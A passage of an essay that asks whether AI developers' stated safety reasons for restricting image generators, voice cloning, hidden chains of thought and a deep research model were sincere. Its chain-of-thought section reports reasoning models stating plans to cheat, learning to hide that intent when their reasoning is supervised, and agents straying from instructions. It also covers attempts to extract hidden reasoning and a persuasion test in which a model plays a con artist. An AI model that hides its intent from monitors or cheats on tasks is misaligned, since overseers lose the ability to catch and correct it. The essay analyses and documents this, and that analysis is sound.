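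Joanne Jang, who had written the 2022 update and now led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, explained the change in an essay, *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*. She wrote that OpenAI was replacing blanket refusals with a narrower focus on real-world harm, and that it did not want to decide who was important enough to deserve special protection. She also argued that it is easier to imagine what could go wrong with a new tool than the uses a refusal would prevent.

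Jang presented this as a change of values, and it was one. She did not argue that faked pictures of politicians had become less dangerous, and a more realistic generator would, if anything, make them more dangerous. The opt-out also puts the burden on the people depicted, who have to know that it exists. Still, OpenAI could say openly that it had undervalued satire without admitting that its earlier fear was fake. It also became cautious again with a new kind of product, the video generator Sora 2. At its launch later that year, OpenAI restricted all video uploads and uploads of images showing a photorealistic person, according to the *Sora 2 System Card*. Fear of lawsuits could also explain these limits, but OpenAI would have had little reason to repeat the 2022 restriction if it had thought that restriction was just for show.

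### Who did the harm

Stable Diffusion's release was close to an experiment on OpenAI's claim, because the model was comparable to DALL-E 2 in quality and anyone could run it without filters. Casper, Christoffersen and Yew report in *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat* that the weights leaked days before the official release, and that Reddit soon banned several forums devoted to AI-generated pornography under its rules against intimate images made without consent. They knew of no clear case of anyone getting particularly offensive pictures from DALL-E 2, and had read posts by people who lost their accounts trying. This evidence is anecdotal, and the Washington Post's tests show that DALL-E 2's filters were imperfect. But within weeks, two models of similar ability had very different records of misuse, and the obvious difference between them was the safeguards.

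Sexual deepfakes existed before 2022. Casper and colleagues cite an estimate that 96% of deepfake videos online were already pornographic, and almost all showed women. The downloadable model made sexual deepfakes easier to produce. Earlier methods needed many pictures of the victim, or skill, or time, but a user could fine-tune a copy of Stable Diffusion on three to five photographs.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), by Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford, found nearly 35,000 downloadable model variants built to depict particular people, 96% of them women. The variants were adaptations of openly available generators, chiefly Stable Diffusion and a later model named Flux, and users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since late 2022. The download count doesn't measure how many people were harmed, and some variants may have produced nothing worse than fan art,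 but many were plainly meant for sexual images.

Figures on child abuse material need more care because analysts find only part of what exists. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and has it removed, counted 20,254 AI-generated images posted to a single dark-web forum in one month of 2023, and judged nearly 3,000 of them criminal under UK law. It reported that offenders were running openly available software on their own computers, where no company could see them. In 2025 the foundation found 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos, up from 13 the year before, an increase that is hard to explain by better searching.

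A larger number often cited alongside these is misleading. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for such reports, received over a million AI-related reports in 2025. Most came from Amazon, which had found existing abuse images while scanning data collected for training AI, so those reports don't measure what people make with generators.

The Grok controversy complicates the pattern so far, which points to open weights. In late December 2025 Elon Musk's social network X made it easy to edit other people's photographs with Grok, and users began asking it to undress women and, in some cases, children. Grok is a hosted model, so its developer, Musk's company xAI, could have blocked these requests at any time. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised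 pictures in 11 days, including around 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate covers all sexualised images, so an unknown, smaller number of real people were undressed without consent. X first limited the tool to paying customers and then, in mid-January 2026, said it would stop edits that put real people in revealing clothes. By then Indonesia had blocked Grok and the British regulator Ofcom had opened an investigation.

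xAI had not held back an image generator over deepfakes and then changed its mind. Most of the documented harm came from developers like it and Stability AI, which had never accepted the restrictions in the first place. The companies that waited are not entirely clear of it. In December 2025 Wired reported that people were trading instructions for getting Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to put clothed women into bikinis. Nobody outside the companies knows how common this was. Grok posted its pictures in public, where campaigners could count them, while a picture made in ChatGPT stays private unless the user shares it.

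Image generators have thus been used for harassment and exploitation, as OpenAI warned, though its restrictions seem to have kept the harm from DALL-E 2 small. There is less evidence to support the warning about political deception. The harm documented here is overwhelmingly sexual, and its targets are mostly private women and girls, and celebrities, whom a rule about politicians would not have protected.

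### What waiting achieved

Casper and colleagues think OpenAI's caution was self-defeating. By publishing impressive results and much of the method, OpenAI showed investors and engineers what was possible, and a copy with few safeguards followed in under five months. OpenAI had foreseen this risk, and Vox quotes its admission that even a harmless preview "could motivate various actors to increase their investment in related technologies."

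A free generator was coming whether or not OpenAI published its paper, although the excitement over DALL-E 2 may well have brought it forward. Stable Diffusion grew out of latent diffusion, an academic method published in December 2021, and Google's researchers were already comparing Imagen with that method in May 2022. Either way, keeping DALL-E 2 and Imagen private did little to delay the abuse, which would probably have started a few months earlier if both companies had published their weights in the spring of 2022.

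The restrictions did more good inside the companies' own products, where millions of people used generators that refused the worst requests. Stability AI also became more restrictive in November 2022, when it released Stable Diffusion 2.0 with most adult images removed from the training data. *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint* (Meyer, 2022) described this as one of the company's controversial choices. Users who disliked the change kept the older version, which Stability AI could not take back.

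Governments have since tried to impose limits that the first developers could not maintain alone. The European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* that an EU ban on apps that generate fake nude pictures of real people has applied since 2 December 2026. The ban also covers AI-generated child abuse material. Legislators added it to the EU's AI Act through an amendment that took effect in July, half a year after the Grok controversy. It lets regulators act against companies that offer such tools in Europe, including hosted services like Grok, but will have much less effect on the copies of Stable Diffusion that people have kept on their own computers since 2022.

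## Voice cloning, 2023 to 2026: withheld while competitors sold it

Voice-cloning software takes a short recording of someone speaking and reads out new text in that person's voice. Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft each announced such a system between June 2023 and June 2024 and kept it from the public, although start-ups were already selling the same service. OpenAI had moved faster with images, allowing face edits in DALL-E 2 four weeks after a free rival appeared. With voices, it waited at least a year after its warning before selling cloning more widely, and then only to customers it had approved.

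### What the developers said

Meta's Voicebox, announced in June 2023, could imitate a voice from a two-second sample. It worked in six languages, eeNews Europe reported, and could remove noise from a recording or change words within it. Meta published neither the model nor its code "because of the potential risks of misuse," but The Independent noted that it did not name specific harms. The decision was unusual for Meta. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had committed himself to open-source AI, The Stack pointed out, and four months earlier the company had released its LLaMA language models under a research licence. Meta limited its statement to "this time" and set no conditions for a later release, so outsiders have few commitments to hold it to.

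OpenAI was more specific in *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024), which introduced Voice Engine, a model that needed 15 seconds of speech to clone a voice. The company warned of "serious risks, which are especially top of mind in an election year," and urged banks to stop using customers' voices as passwords. It also said that any broad deployment should verify that the original speaker was knowingly adding their voice, and should include a "no-go voice list" to block voices too similar to those of prominent people.

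OpenAI was already earning money from cloned voices, and withheld only the option for customers to supply a voice of their own. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), Voice Engine had produced ChatGPT's spoken voices since September 2023 and, since that November, six voices that developers could build into their own apps. All of these voices imitated professional actors chosen for the job. The model needs no extra training to copy a new speaker. It starts with random noise and gradually refines it into the sound that person would probably make when reading the text.

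The Japan Times (2024) reported that OpenAI had told journalists it would give up to 100 developers access to the preview through an application process, but cut the number to about 10 after hearing from policymakers, industry experts, educators and creative workers. These developers had to get the speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated, and they could not let individual users create voices. OpenAI watermarked the audio and monitored how the developers used it.

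In June 2024, Microsoft researchers claimed in the paper *VALL-E 2* that their system was the first to reach "human parity" in copying a voice it had not trained on. They meant that its speech scored higher than genuine recordings for accuracy, naturalness and similarity to the speaker. They tested it on only two standard collections of speech, so the result doesn't show that the system could fool a relative on the telephone. Their demonstrations used samples of three, five and ten seconds.

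On its *VALL-E Family* web page, Microsoft calls VALL-E 2 "purely a research project" that it has no plans to put into a product or open to the public. It lists two possible misuses, fooling voice-identification systems and impersonating a particular person. Microsoft doesn't explicitly say that it is withholding VALL-E 2 because of these risks, so its hazard claim is weaker than Meta's or OpenAI's. But it does say that any real-world use with new speakers should include a way to ensure that they approve and a model that detects generated speech.

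### What was already on sale

When OpenAI announced Voice Engine, Fortune (2024) reported that a number of start-ups already sold voice cloning, and that the public could use some of it. Microsoft put its Personal Voice service, which lets approved customers build apps that copy their users' voices, on general sale on 21 May 2024, according to the Microsoft blog post *Personal Voice upgraded to v2.1 in Azure AI Speech* (Bohan_Li1, 2025). Weeks later, Microsoft's researchers presented VALL-E 2 as a project with no route to a product.

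People were also misusing the technology by then. In January 2024, just before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received automated calls that imitated President Joe Biden's voice. The following month, the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, made AI-generated voices in such robocalls illegal, according to Slator's *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual Generative Voice Engine*. A commentator for GZERO Media recalled that criminals had sent parents voice messages that sounded like their children in trouble and asked for money. He or she thought these cases made the danger so clear that OpenAI did not need a small trial to understand it. That is fair about the kind of harm to expect, but unlike news reports of fraud, a trial can also show whether consent rules and monitoring work.

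These cases show that the hazard was real, but not how large it was. Someone who sends money after a frightening call may never learn whether they heard a cloned voice or just an upset stranger, so any count of cloned-voice fraud that relies on victims' reports will be unreliable.

How much fraud OpenAI prevented is even harder to estimate. A scammer OpenAI turned away could go to a start-up, so one more seller may have added little risk. OpenAI had used that kind of argument in May 2019 to justify publishing a larger GPT-2, and it could have used it again in 2024 to justify releasing voice cloning. It could also have defended withholding the tool by arguing that it would bring cloning to far more people than a start-up could, but it did not make that case in either of its 2024 posts.

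Keeping the preview small meant that some people with good reasons to want a cloned voice could not use Voice Engine. Doctors at one of OpenAI's test partners, a neuroscience institute affiliated with Brown University, used it to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour, working from the soundtrack of a video recorded for a school project. A system that needs only 15 seconds of audio is valuable to both patients like her and fraudsters, because either may have only a short clip of the voice they want to clone.

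### Who can clone a voice in late 2026

OpenAI changed its position during 2025. In March it was still "exploring ways to allow developers to bring their own custom voices," in a statement that Neowin quoted. By December it was announcing broader access. *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) recommended custom voices to companies that wanted a distinctive brand voice or a customer-support agent, and said that OpenAI limited them to eligible customers "to ensure safe use of this technology." The same limit applied in September 2026, when OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) told developers who wanted custom voices to contact the sales team.

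The most visible change before the release was that OpenAI was now selling voice models that businesses could use to answer their telephones. It was competing with companies such as ElevenLabs in what VentureBeat called a crowded market. In the December post, Salama did not argue that impersonation had become less of a danger. Watermarks can't explain the timing, because OpenAI had already put them on Voice Engine's output in 2024.

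ChatGPT still does not let users clone a voice. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), they choose among nine preset voices, and safeguards are meant to stop the model from imitating a real person. According to OpenAI's guide to custom voices, any API customer can also create a voice by describing it in words, such as a warm adult voice with a medium pitch, without uploading a recording.

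Microsoft has still not released VALL-E 2, but it sells much the same ability under other names. In April 2026 it added a feature to its MAI-Voice-1 model that creates custom voices from a few seconds of audio, as it announced in *Announcing 3 new world class MAI models, available in Foundry*. The next version works from clips of 5 to 60 seconds. Customers must apply for access and, once approved, upload a recording of the speaker's consent, according to Microsoft's *MAI Voice 2 Model Card*.

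xAI, a newer competitor and the developer of Grok, asks for less. It invites customers in the United States, except in Illinois, to upload a voice sample and start using the cloned voice immediately.

### Whether the companies met their own conditions

OpenAI and Microsoft both stated their conditions before they expanded their cloning services, so readers can compare those conditions with the safeguards the companies later described.

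| Condition stated in 2024 | Safeguard the company has since described |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: verify that the speaker is knowingly adding their voice | The speaker records a set sentence of consent, and the voice must match the sample |
| OpenAI: a no-go list that blocks voices too close to those of prominent people | No such list in the guide, only an instruction not to imitate real people |
| Microsoft: a way to ensure that the speaker approves | The speaker records a statement that names the company using the voice |
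| Microsoft: a model that detects generated speech | A watermark, and a detector for speech made with Microsoft's own service |

Both companies have largely met the condition about consent. In 2024 OpenAI's partners only promised to obtain it, whereas customers now have to supply a recording of the speaker giving it, and OpenAI rejects the request if that voice doesn't match the sample to be cloned. But OpenAI publishes the consent sentence, which in English begins "I am the owner of this voice", so a fraudster could use another company's software to generate it in the victim's voice. OpenAI's guide describes no test for generated speech. The review of each customer is probably the stronger barrier, because a business that has applied under its own name has more to lose than an anonymous caller. The possibility of faked consent also makes Microsoft's claim in *Introducing MAI-Voice-2* that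 "no unlicensed voice cloning is possible" look too strong, unless the company has checks it hasn't described.

Microsoft has only partly met its condition about detection. It adds a watermark to each Personal Voice recording and lets eligible customers check for it, but this identifies only speech from Microsoft's own service. A bank that wanted to know whether a caller's voice was synthetic would also need to detect speech from other services.

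OpenAI may well keep a no-go list without telling developers. It could also argue that it doesn't need one yet, since it made the list a condition for broad deployment and still restricts cloning to selected customers. That argument is weaker for voices made from written descriptions, which every API customer can use. A user could describe a famous actor's accent, pitch and rasp without naming the actor, and checking the generated audio against a no-go list would be the natural way to catch the result.

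### How much the restraint counts for

When a company gives up sales that its competitors are making, that is evidence that its concern is sincere, because a company faking the concern would lose the same sales. The evidence is stronger if the company gave up a lot and had no other reason to wait.

How much OpenAI gave up by withholding voice cloning is difficult to measure. It kept selling preset voices throughout, and perhaps few customers wanted a clone in 2024. But OpenAI had originally planned a trial for 100 developers, which it would have had little reason to do if it expected hardly any of them to want it. The sudden cut to about 10 is some of the best evidence that worries about misuse affected the decision. It also suggests that outside objections did more to change OpenAI's mind than its own tests, which had begun long before.

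Legal exposure is a more plausible alternative. Someone whose voice a customer had copied without permission might sue OpenAI as well as the customer, and in March 2024 New Hampshire authorities were still investigating the Biden calls. xAI gives no reason for excluding Illinois, but a law in that state lets people sue companies that collect their voiceprints without consent. Fear of lawsuits and fear of misuse are hard to separate, since the lawsuits would be about the misuse. A company worried only about lawsuits could still have described the danger honestly without saying that lawsuits were the reason it cared.

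OpenAI's decision to withhold Voice Engine also suited Microsoft, a major OpenAI investor, which put Personal Voice on general sale less than two months after the Voice Engine announcement. There is no sign that Microsoft asked OpenAI to stay out of the market, and OpenAI later entered it.

Microsoft gave up very little by withholding VALL-E 2, because anyone it approved could buy voice cloning from another part of the company. Withholding the model is therefore weak evidence that Microsoft's concern was sincere. The application process for the products it does sell is better evidence, because it turns away some people who would pay. OpenAI's limits on custom voices are also better evidence, because they were still in place in September 2026, when the election it had worried about was long over and it had a finished product to sell. But software companies often send buyers of their more expensive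 products to a sales team for reasons unrelated to safety, so this evidence is limited too.

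## Hidden reasoning, 2024 to 2026: a safety reason given beside a commercial one

When OpenAI launched its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it hid most of the reasoning the model wrote before answering. OpenAI gave a commercial reason alongside its safety reason, so this time critics did not have to infer a commercial motive.

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, and this text is called its chain of thought. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, gives an example in which Claude finds the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. Dividing 1071 by 462 leaves a remainder of 147, dividing 462 by 147 leaves 21, and 21 divides 147 exactly, so the answer is 21. On harder problems the working includes false starts and corrections. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* describes o1 as an extension of an older trick, telling a model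 to "think step by step". OpenAI went further by training o1 to reason this way with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 solved 74% of the problems on a difficult US school mathematics exam with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for its earlier model GPT-4o.

### The reasons OpenAI gave

In that launch post, OpenAI attributed its decision to "user experience, competitive advantage, and the option to pursue the chain of thought monitoring." It explained only the last at any length.

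OpenAI hoped to monitor the model by reading its chain of thought, for example to catch it planning to manipulate a user. The model has to write freely for this to work. If OpenAI trained the chain to follow its content rules or to please readers, the model might learn to write acceptable reasoning whatever it was actually doing. But a chain without that training may contain things OpenAI does not want customers to read, so the company chose not to train it this way and to hide it from users. Users instead saw a summary written by a model, and OpenAI taught o1 to repeat any useful ideas from the chain in its answer. The company acknowledged that the decision had disadvantages.

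OpenAI later published evidence for the first half of this argument. Its *Chain of thought monitoring* reported that reasoning models often openly state plans to cheat, with phrases such as "Let's hack", and that a second model can flag these statements. Models can learn to hide their intent and continue misbehaving if their chain of thought is strongly supervised. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) added that reading the chain can be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and outputs.

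The argument is weaker when it moves from monitoring the chain of thought to keeping it secret. OpenAI can read the chain whether or not its customers can. Secrecy helps only indirectly, by preventing complaints that might tempt the company to train the model to produce a cleaner chain. That concern is reasonable, but a summary already addresses it, because a separate model can leave out the offensive parts without affecting the model that does the reasoning. The need for monitoring is therefore a reason to hide the raw text, but not to keep the summary brief.

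OpenAI also wrote in the launch post that it could not train compliance with its policies onto the chain of thought, but a few paragraphs earlier it had credited part of o1's safety to building those policies into the chain. On a set of harmful prompts designed to be difficult, GPT-4o responded safely to 71% and o1-preview, the version available at the time, to 93%. The two statements may be compatible, since teaching a model to consult rules while it reasons is different from penalising it for what it writes, but OpenAI did not explain where it drew the line.

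OpenAI did not explain "competitive advantage" either, though the meaning is easy to guess. A rival that collects only the answer 21 can use it to check its own model's arithmetic, but if it also collects the three divisions, it has a method for its model to imitate. Training one model on another's output is called distillation, and written reasoning is especially useful for it. *OpenAI's o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses* (Jackson, 2025) reported that OpenAI threatened to ban users who tried to trick o1 into revealing its full chain. Either the safety reason or the commercial one could explain the threats.

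### After DeepSeek's R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight reasoning model that displayed its whole chain of thought. Its app soon replaced OpenAI's as the most downloaded free app in the United States. When a Reddit user asked whether OpenAI would ever release its models' reasoning, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised a much more detailed version soon, with "credit to r1 for updating us", according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Been on “The Wrong Side of History”*. Chief product officer Kevin Weil wrote on Reddit that "showing all chain of thought leads to competitive distillation", but that keen users wanted to see it and OpenAI would look for a balance.

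On 6 February OpenAI changed the display for o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model. Free and paying users now got a longer account of the model's steps, but they still did not see the raw chain of thought. OpenAI told Jackson that it first processed the text by simplifying complicated passages, removing "unsafe" ones and translating the result into the user's language. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown also said that these were not the raw chains, only "a big step closer", as quoted in Mezha.Media's *OpenAI will now demonstrate the o3 mini reasoning process in more detail* (2025). Users could not tell what OpenAI had removed, or whether a step that looked clear had been confused in the original.

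OpenAI's explanations had also shifted. Its representative told Jackson that the raw chain stayed hidden because it was "hard to understand". Before the update, the company had described its short summaries as a trade-off between speed and accuracy. Both explanations concern "user experience" rather than monitoring.

R1's popularity makes the first explanation less convincing. In March, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Altman called the visible chain "sort of transfixing" and said DeepSeek had caught on because of it and the free access. He maintained that OpenAI had had good reasons for hiding its own chain, but said that hiding a feature meant "we leave space for somebody else to have a viral moment." Brown recalled that people whom OpenAI briefed before o1's launch had usually grasped its importance when they saw the chain appear live. So the company knew in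 2024 that it was hiding something impressive. With voice cloning, forgone sales were some evidence that a developer's fear of misuse was sincere. OpenAI also gave up commercial appeal by hiding the chain, but doing so protected the product from copying, which makes its motive much harder to interpret.

### Google and Anthropic show less

During 2025 Google and Anthropic moved from fuller displays of reasoning to summaries rather than following DeepSeek, so competition did not simply push developers towards openness. Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, its documentation for that year's Claude 4 models, described the text these models returned as a summary of the full reasoning. OpenAI kept its hosted models' raw chains of thought hidden but exposed those of the open-weight models it released in August 2025.

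Commercial motives could explain all of this. A company shows more reasoning when that wins customers, shows less when it fears copying, and has little to protect in a model it gives away. But an explanation that fits both showing and hiding is hard to prove wrong, so its fit with the 2025 record is weak evidence for it.

The open-weight release is more informative about OpenAI's safety reason, because it affects only one of that reason's two parts. The company had said it did not want users to see an unaligned chain of thought. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read everything it writes without a filter controlled by OpenAI, so by August 2025 the company evidently found that exposure tolerable for some models. The release does not affect the other part, the rule against training the chain, since a developer can publish a chain without having trained it to look good.

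By late 2026 all three companies were hiding the raw reasoning of their hosted models and objecting strongly to distillation, but they described the harm differently.

| Company | What its hosted models showed in 2025 | What they show in late 2026 | What the company says is wrong with copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Short summaries, then longer edited accounts | No raw reasoning | It can transfer hacking skills |
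| Anthropic | A fuller display, then summaries | Summaries, which newer models return only on request | Copies lack Claude's safeguards |
| Google | A fuller display, then summaries | No raw reasoning | It is theft of intellectual property |

### Copying becomes a safety problem

In January 2025 Weil had called distillation "competitive", but a year later developers were presenting it as a public hazard. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the industry's safety body, called chains of thought a prime target and warned that people could copy a model's abilities without its safety measures. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accused DeepSeek of running more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude, partly to capture its reasoning. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in a memo to the US Congress, according to The Decoder's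 *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. Concern about DeepSeek was now a reason for American developers to show less of their models' reasoning, although the company had earlier embarrassed OpenAI into showing more.

Anthropic set out the safety argument most fully in *Preserved thinking*, a notice to customers about new restrictions. It wrote that a system trained on Claude's reasoning can inherit abilities without the safeguards Anthropic has built against cyberattacks and weapons development. The company encrypts the reasoning and warns in its developer guide that Claude may refuse requests to reveal it. Customers still pay for all the hidden text. The guide gives "preventing misuse" as the reason for summarizing the reasoning, but it gives faster responses as the main benefit of leaving out even the summary.

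*Combatting adversarial distillation*, which OpenAI published on 20 November 2026, has one section on why distillation is a safety issue and another on why exact reasoning matters for cybersecurity. O'Shei (2026) recounts in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that the company trained student models on coding and defensive security tasks, and that those trained on exact reasoning chains outperformed those trained on summaries. OpenAI also measured how often its own testers could extract hidden reasoning from earlier in a conversation. They succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time with its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The first figure suggests that, until very recently, OpenAI was hiding the chain from ordinary customers much more reliably than from anyone determined to copy it.

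Outside research casts doubt on how much secrecy achieves, even when the exact reasoning stays hidden. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, concluded that a defence probably fails if it leaks enough for someone to roughly reconstruct the reasoning. OpenAI gave its student models only light further training, so its result and theirs may both be right. If a determined copier can do nearly as well without the exact text, hiding that text does little to protect the developer's revenue or the public. Reducing how much copiers collect may help more, and Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut it by 90 to 99%.

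OpenAI's other worry in 2024, about what users might read in a raw chain, has better independent support. Research featured in Schneier (2026), *Stealing AI Reasoning Traces*, found that hidden reasoning can contain hazardous information even when the model refuses the request in its visible answer. Even a developer with no rivals would have a reason to filter such text, but it would not need to hide the reasoning behind a sum or a spelling correction.

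Hiding the chain also creates a safety risk. O'Shei objects that the chain often contains the first sign that an AI agent, a model working through a task by itself, has stopped following instructions, and that a customer who cannot read it may notice only after the damage is done. OpenAI gives the same reason for monitoring the chain, and O'Shei applies it to the people who run the agents. OpenAI can reply that it watches for such problems itself, but customers then have to trust it to notice them and to care about the same mistakes they do.

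### Judging a motive the developer admitted

OpenAI named competition as one reason for hiding the reasoning in its September 2024 post, so its response to R1 did not reveal a hidden motive. Anyone who believed the post should have expected the display to change when the market did. Altman credited a rival's product for the change, not a new safety finding, which is good evidence that competition decided how much of the reasoning users saw. The change is not evidence that OpenAI's interest in monitoring was fake, because showing users a longer summary did not interfere with monitoring.

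Critics have a fairer complaint about emphasis. OpenAI gave monitoring a paragraph and competition two words, so a casual reader could easily have thought monitoring was the main reason. Within five months, its product chief was citing distillation as the reason for the continued secrecy. Listing several motives without ranking them is honest, but it also lets a company stress whichever one suits the audience.

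The later shift, from treating copying as a business problem to treating it as a danger, deserves more suspicion than the o3-mini change. The danger is plausible, since a copy that refuses nothing could do more harm than the original. But the companies would want to stop copying even if every copy were safe, and the new argument justifies hiding the same text from the same rivals. OpenAI did state both concerns in September 2026, when it wrote in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that extracted reasoning can reveal withheld information and help others reproduce a model. A useful test would be whether developers give raw chains to vetted outside safety researchers, since a company worried mainly about misuse should readily share them with people who could learn a lot from them and have no rival model to train.

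The plan to monitor the chain of thought and avoid training it is the part of OpenAI's 2024 safety reason that has lasted best. OpenAI now counts chain-of-thought monitoring among its working defences, as it explains in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. But it has not always followed its rule against training the chain. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, from Redwood Research, an AI safety group outside the company, reports that the models that score OpenAI's systems during training had access to the chains in some runs. Anthropic made the same mistake with several models, including Mythos. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the evidence that the error had not made its models harder to monitor. OpenAI had hidden the chain in 2024 partly so that it could leave it untrained, but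 the lapse came from its own training process, so hiding the chain from customers could not have prevented it.

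## Deep research and persuasion, 2025: a reason withdrawn within a day

In February 2025 OpenAI gave a safety reason for keeping its new deep research model out of its API. It said it was still working out how to assess AI persuasion, but withdrew this reason the same day. Four months later it put the model in the API, and by then it no longer treated persuasion as one of the severe dangers it tests for before a release.

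The model powers deep research, a ChatGPT tool that OpenAI launched on 2 February. A user asks a question, and the model searches the web, adjusts its search based on what it finds, and writes a report with citations. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* recommended it even for shoppers choosing a car or a refrigerator. *We're in Deep Research* pointed out that the launch came with no system card and no published safety tests. OpenAI released the card on 25 February, when it extended the tool to $20-a-month subscribers; it had been limited to those paying $200. Willison (2025), in *Deep research System Card*, gave the new monthly limits as 120 queries for $200 subscribers and 10 for $20 subscribers.

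### Persuasion as a tracked risk

OpenAI's policy on catastrophic risks was still in its first version, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which covered four kinds of danger: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, models that act autonomously, and persuasion, the risk that a model convinces people to change their beliefs or act on them. As with GPT-2, the worry was largely about cost. Highly persuasive content, such as a one-to-one conversation or a polished podcast, usually takes a lot of human effort, but a model could produce anything up to its own level of skill for almost nothing.

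| Risk level | What the model can match or do | Why OpenAI drew the line there |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Such articles are already common and have little effect |
| Medium | A typical opinion piece, or a conversation with a randomly chosen person | It would be like hiring a large, cheap, moderately skilled workforce |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | It could dramatically affect elections |
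| Critical | Convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | It would be a weapon for controlling states and extracting secrets |

Altman took the upper levels seriously. He expected AI to surpass people at persuasion long before it surpassed them in general intelligence, and thought this might lead to "some very strange outcomes" (quoted in The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks*).

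Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI could release a model only if it rated medium or lower with its safeguards in place. Deep research rated medium for persuasion and the other three dangers. The rules therefore allowed OpenAI to release it anywhere, including the API, and holding it back over persuasion would have been a precaution the rules didn't require.

### The deleted sentence

The first version of OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) tied the model's absence from the API to the company's work on persuasion. Later that day OpenAI corrected the card, explaining that the wording had been wrong and that the two matters were separate. The corrected version still states that the company is reconsidering how to assess persuasion, but it no longer connects this with the API.

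The rest of the passage makes the deleted link easy to understand. OpenAI argues that deep research is a poor tool for mass persuasion because it is slow, uses a lot of computing power and has low usage limits. But the usage limits belong to the ChatGPT subscription, not to the model. A propagandist with 10 queries a month can do very little, but with API access could pay by use and have a program send the requests. Someone at OpenAI who followed the card's argument could reasonably have wanted to settle the persuasion question before opening the API.

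The web version of OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) also bears the date 25 February, but someone evidently changed it later. One of its tables lists the categories of danger that OpenAI adopted only in April, which leave out persuasion, while the text further down still counts persuasion among four categories. The web version also lacks the written results of the persuasion tests, but the hacking and biology results are missing too, so OpenAI doesn't seem to have singled persuasion out. The persuasion section doesn't mention the correction in either version, so a reader today would not learn from it that OpenAI had ever given persuasion as a reason for withholding the model.

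### How OpenAI tested persuasion

OpenAI based the medium rating on three tests. The first, ChangeMyView, used posts from a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Human graders read a post and one reply, written by a model or a person, and scored the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. OpenAI collected 3,000 of these scores. For deep research and the other models, a randomly chosen reply beat a randomly chosen human reply roughly 80 to 90% of the time. None of the models passed 95%, the point at which OpenAI would have called a model far better than people.

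The other two tests were games between AI models. In MakeMePay, deep research played a con artist and GPT-4o played someone who had just received $100. Deep research got a payment in 36% of 1,000 conversations. In MakeMeSay, it had to get GPT-4o to say a secret word, such as "crate", and won only if GPT-4o could not identify the word afterwards. Deep research won 24% of the time. The smaller o3-mini won 62% of the time, and GPT-4o also did better than deep research.

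None of these tests measured whether a person changed their mind. The graders in ChangeMyView judged arguments addressed to somebody else, and in the two games the target was an AI model. OpenAI also switched off web browsing for the games, reasoning that a conversation needs no outside information. But a con artist with a research tool would look up the victim first, and elsewhere in the card OpenAI lists assembling personal details from many websites as a privacy risk. OpenAI itself acknowledged that real persuasion depends on how a message is personalised, distributed and repeated over time.

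The results weaken the deleted reason. Developers could already use GPT-4o through the API, and it was about as persuasive as deep research on the Reddit posts and better at the word game. Keeping deep research out of the API would therefore have done little to hinder a manipulator, which makes it easier to believe that persuasion was never the reason for the delay.

### Persuasion leaves the framework

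On 15 April, seven weeks after the card, OpenAI published the second version of the framework, the one with the clause on rivals' releases, which no longer tracked persuasion. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explained that the company would instead handle the risk through its Model Spec (which sets out how its models should behave), limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Goldman and Kahn's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that OpenAI would stop assessing models for persuasion before releasing them.

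OpenAI now tracked a danger only if it met five criteria. It had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A danger counted as new if nobody could have caused the same harm at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021. OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit the criteria, but did not say which one it failed. It added that many of the problems persuasion raised needed solutions from society as a whole, such as laws on labelling where content comes from.

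The only criterion OpenAI hinted at was severity, which it defined as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But its 2023 threshold was almost the same, with "many individuals" in place of thousands, and it tracked persuasion then. So either OpenAI had come to think persuasion was less dangerous, or one of the other criteria excluded it.

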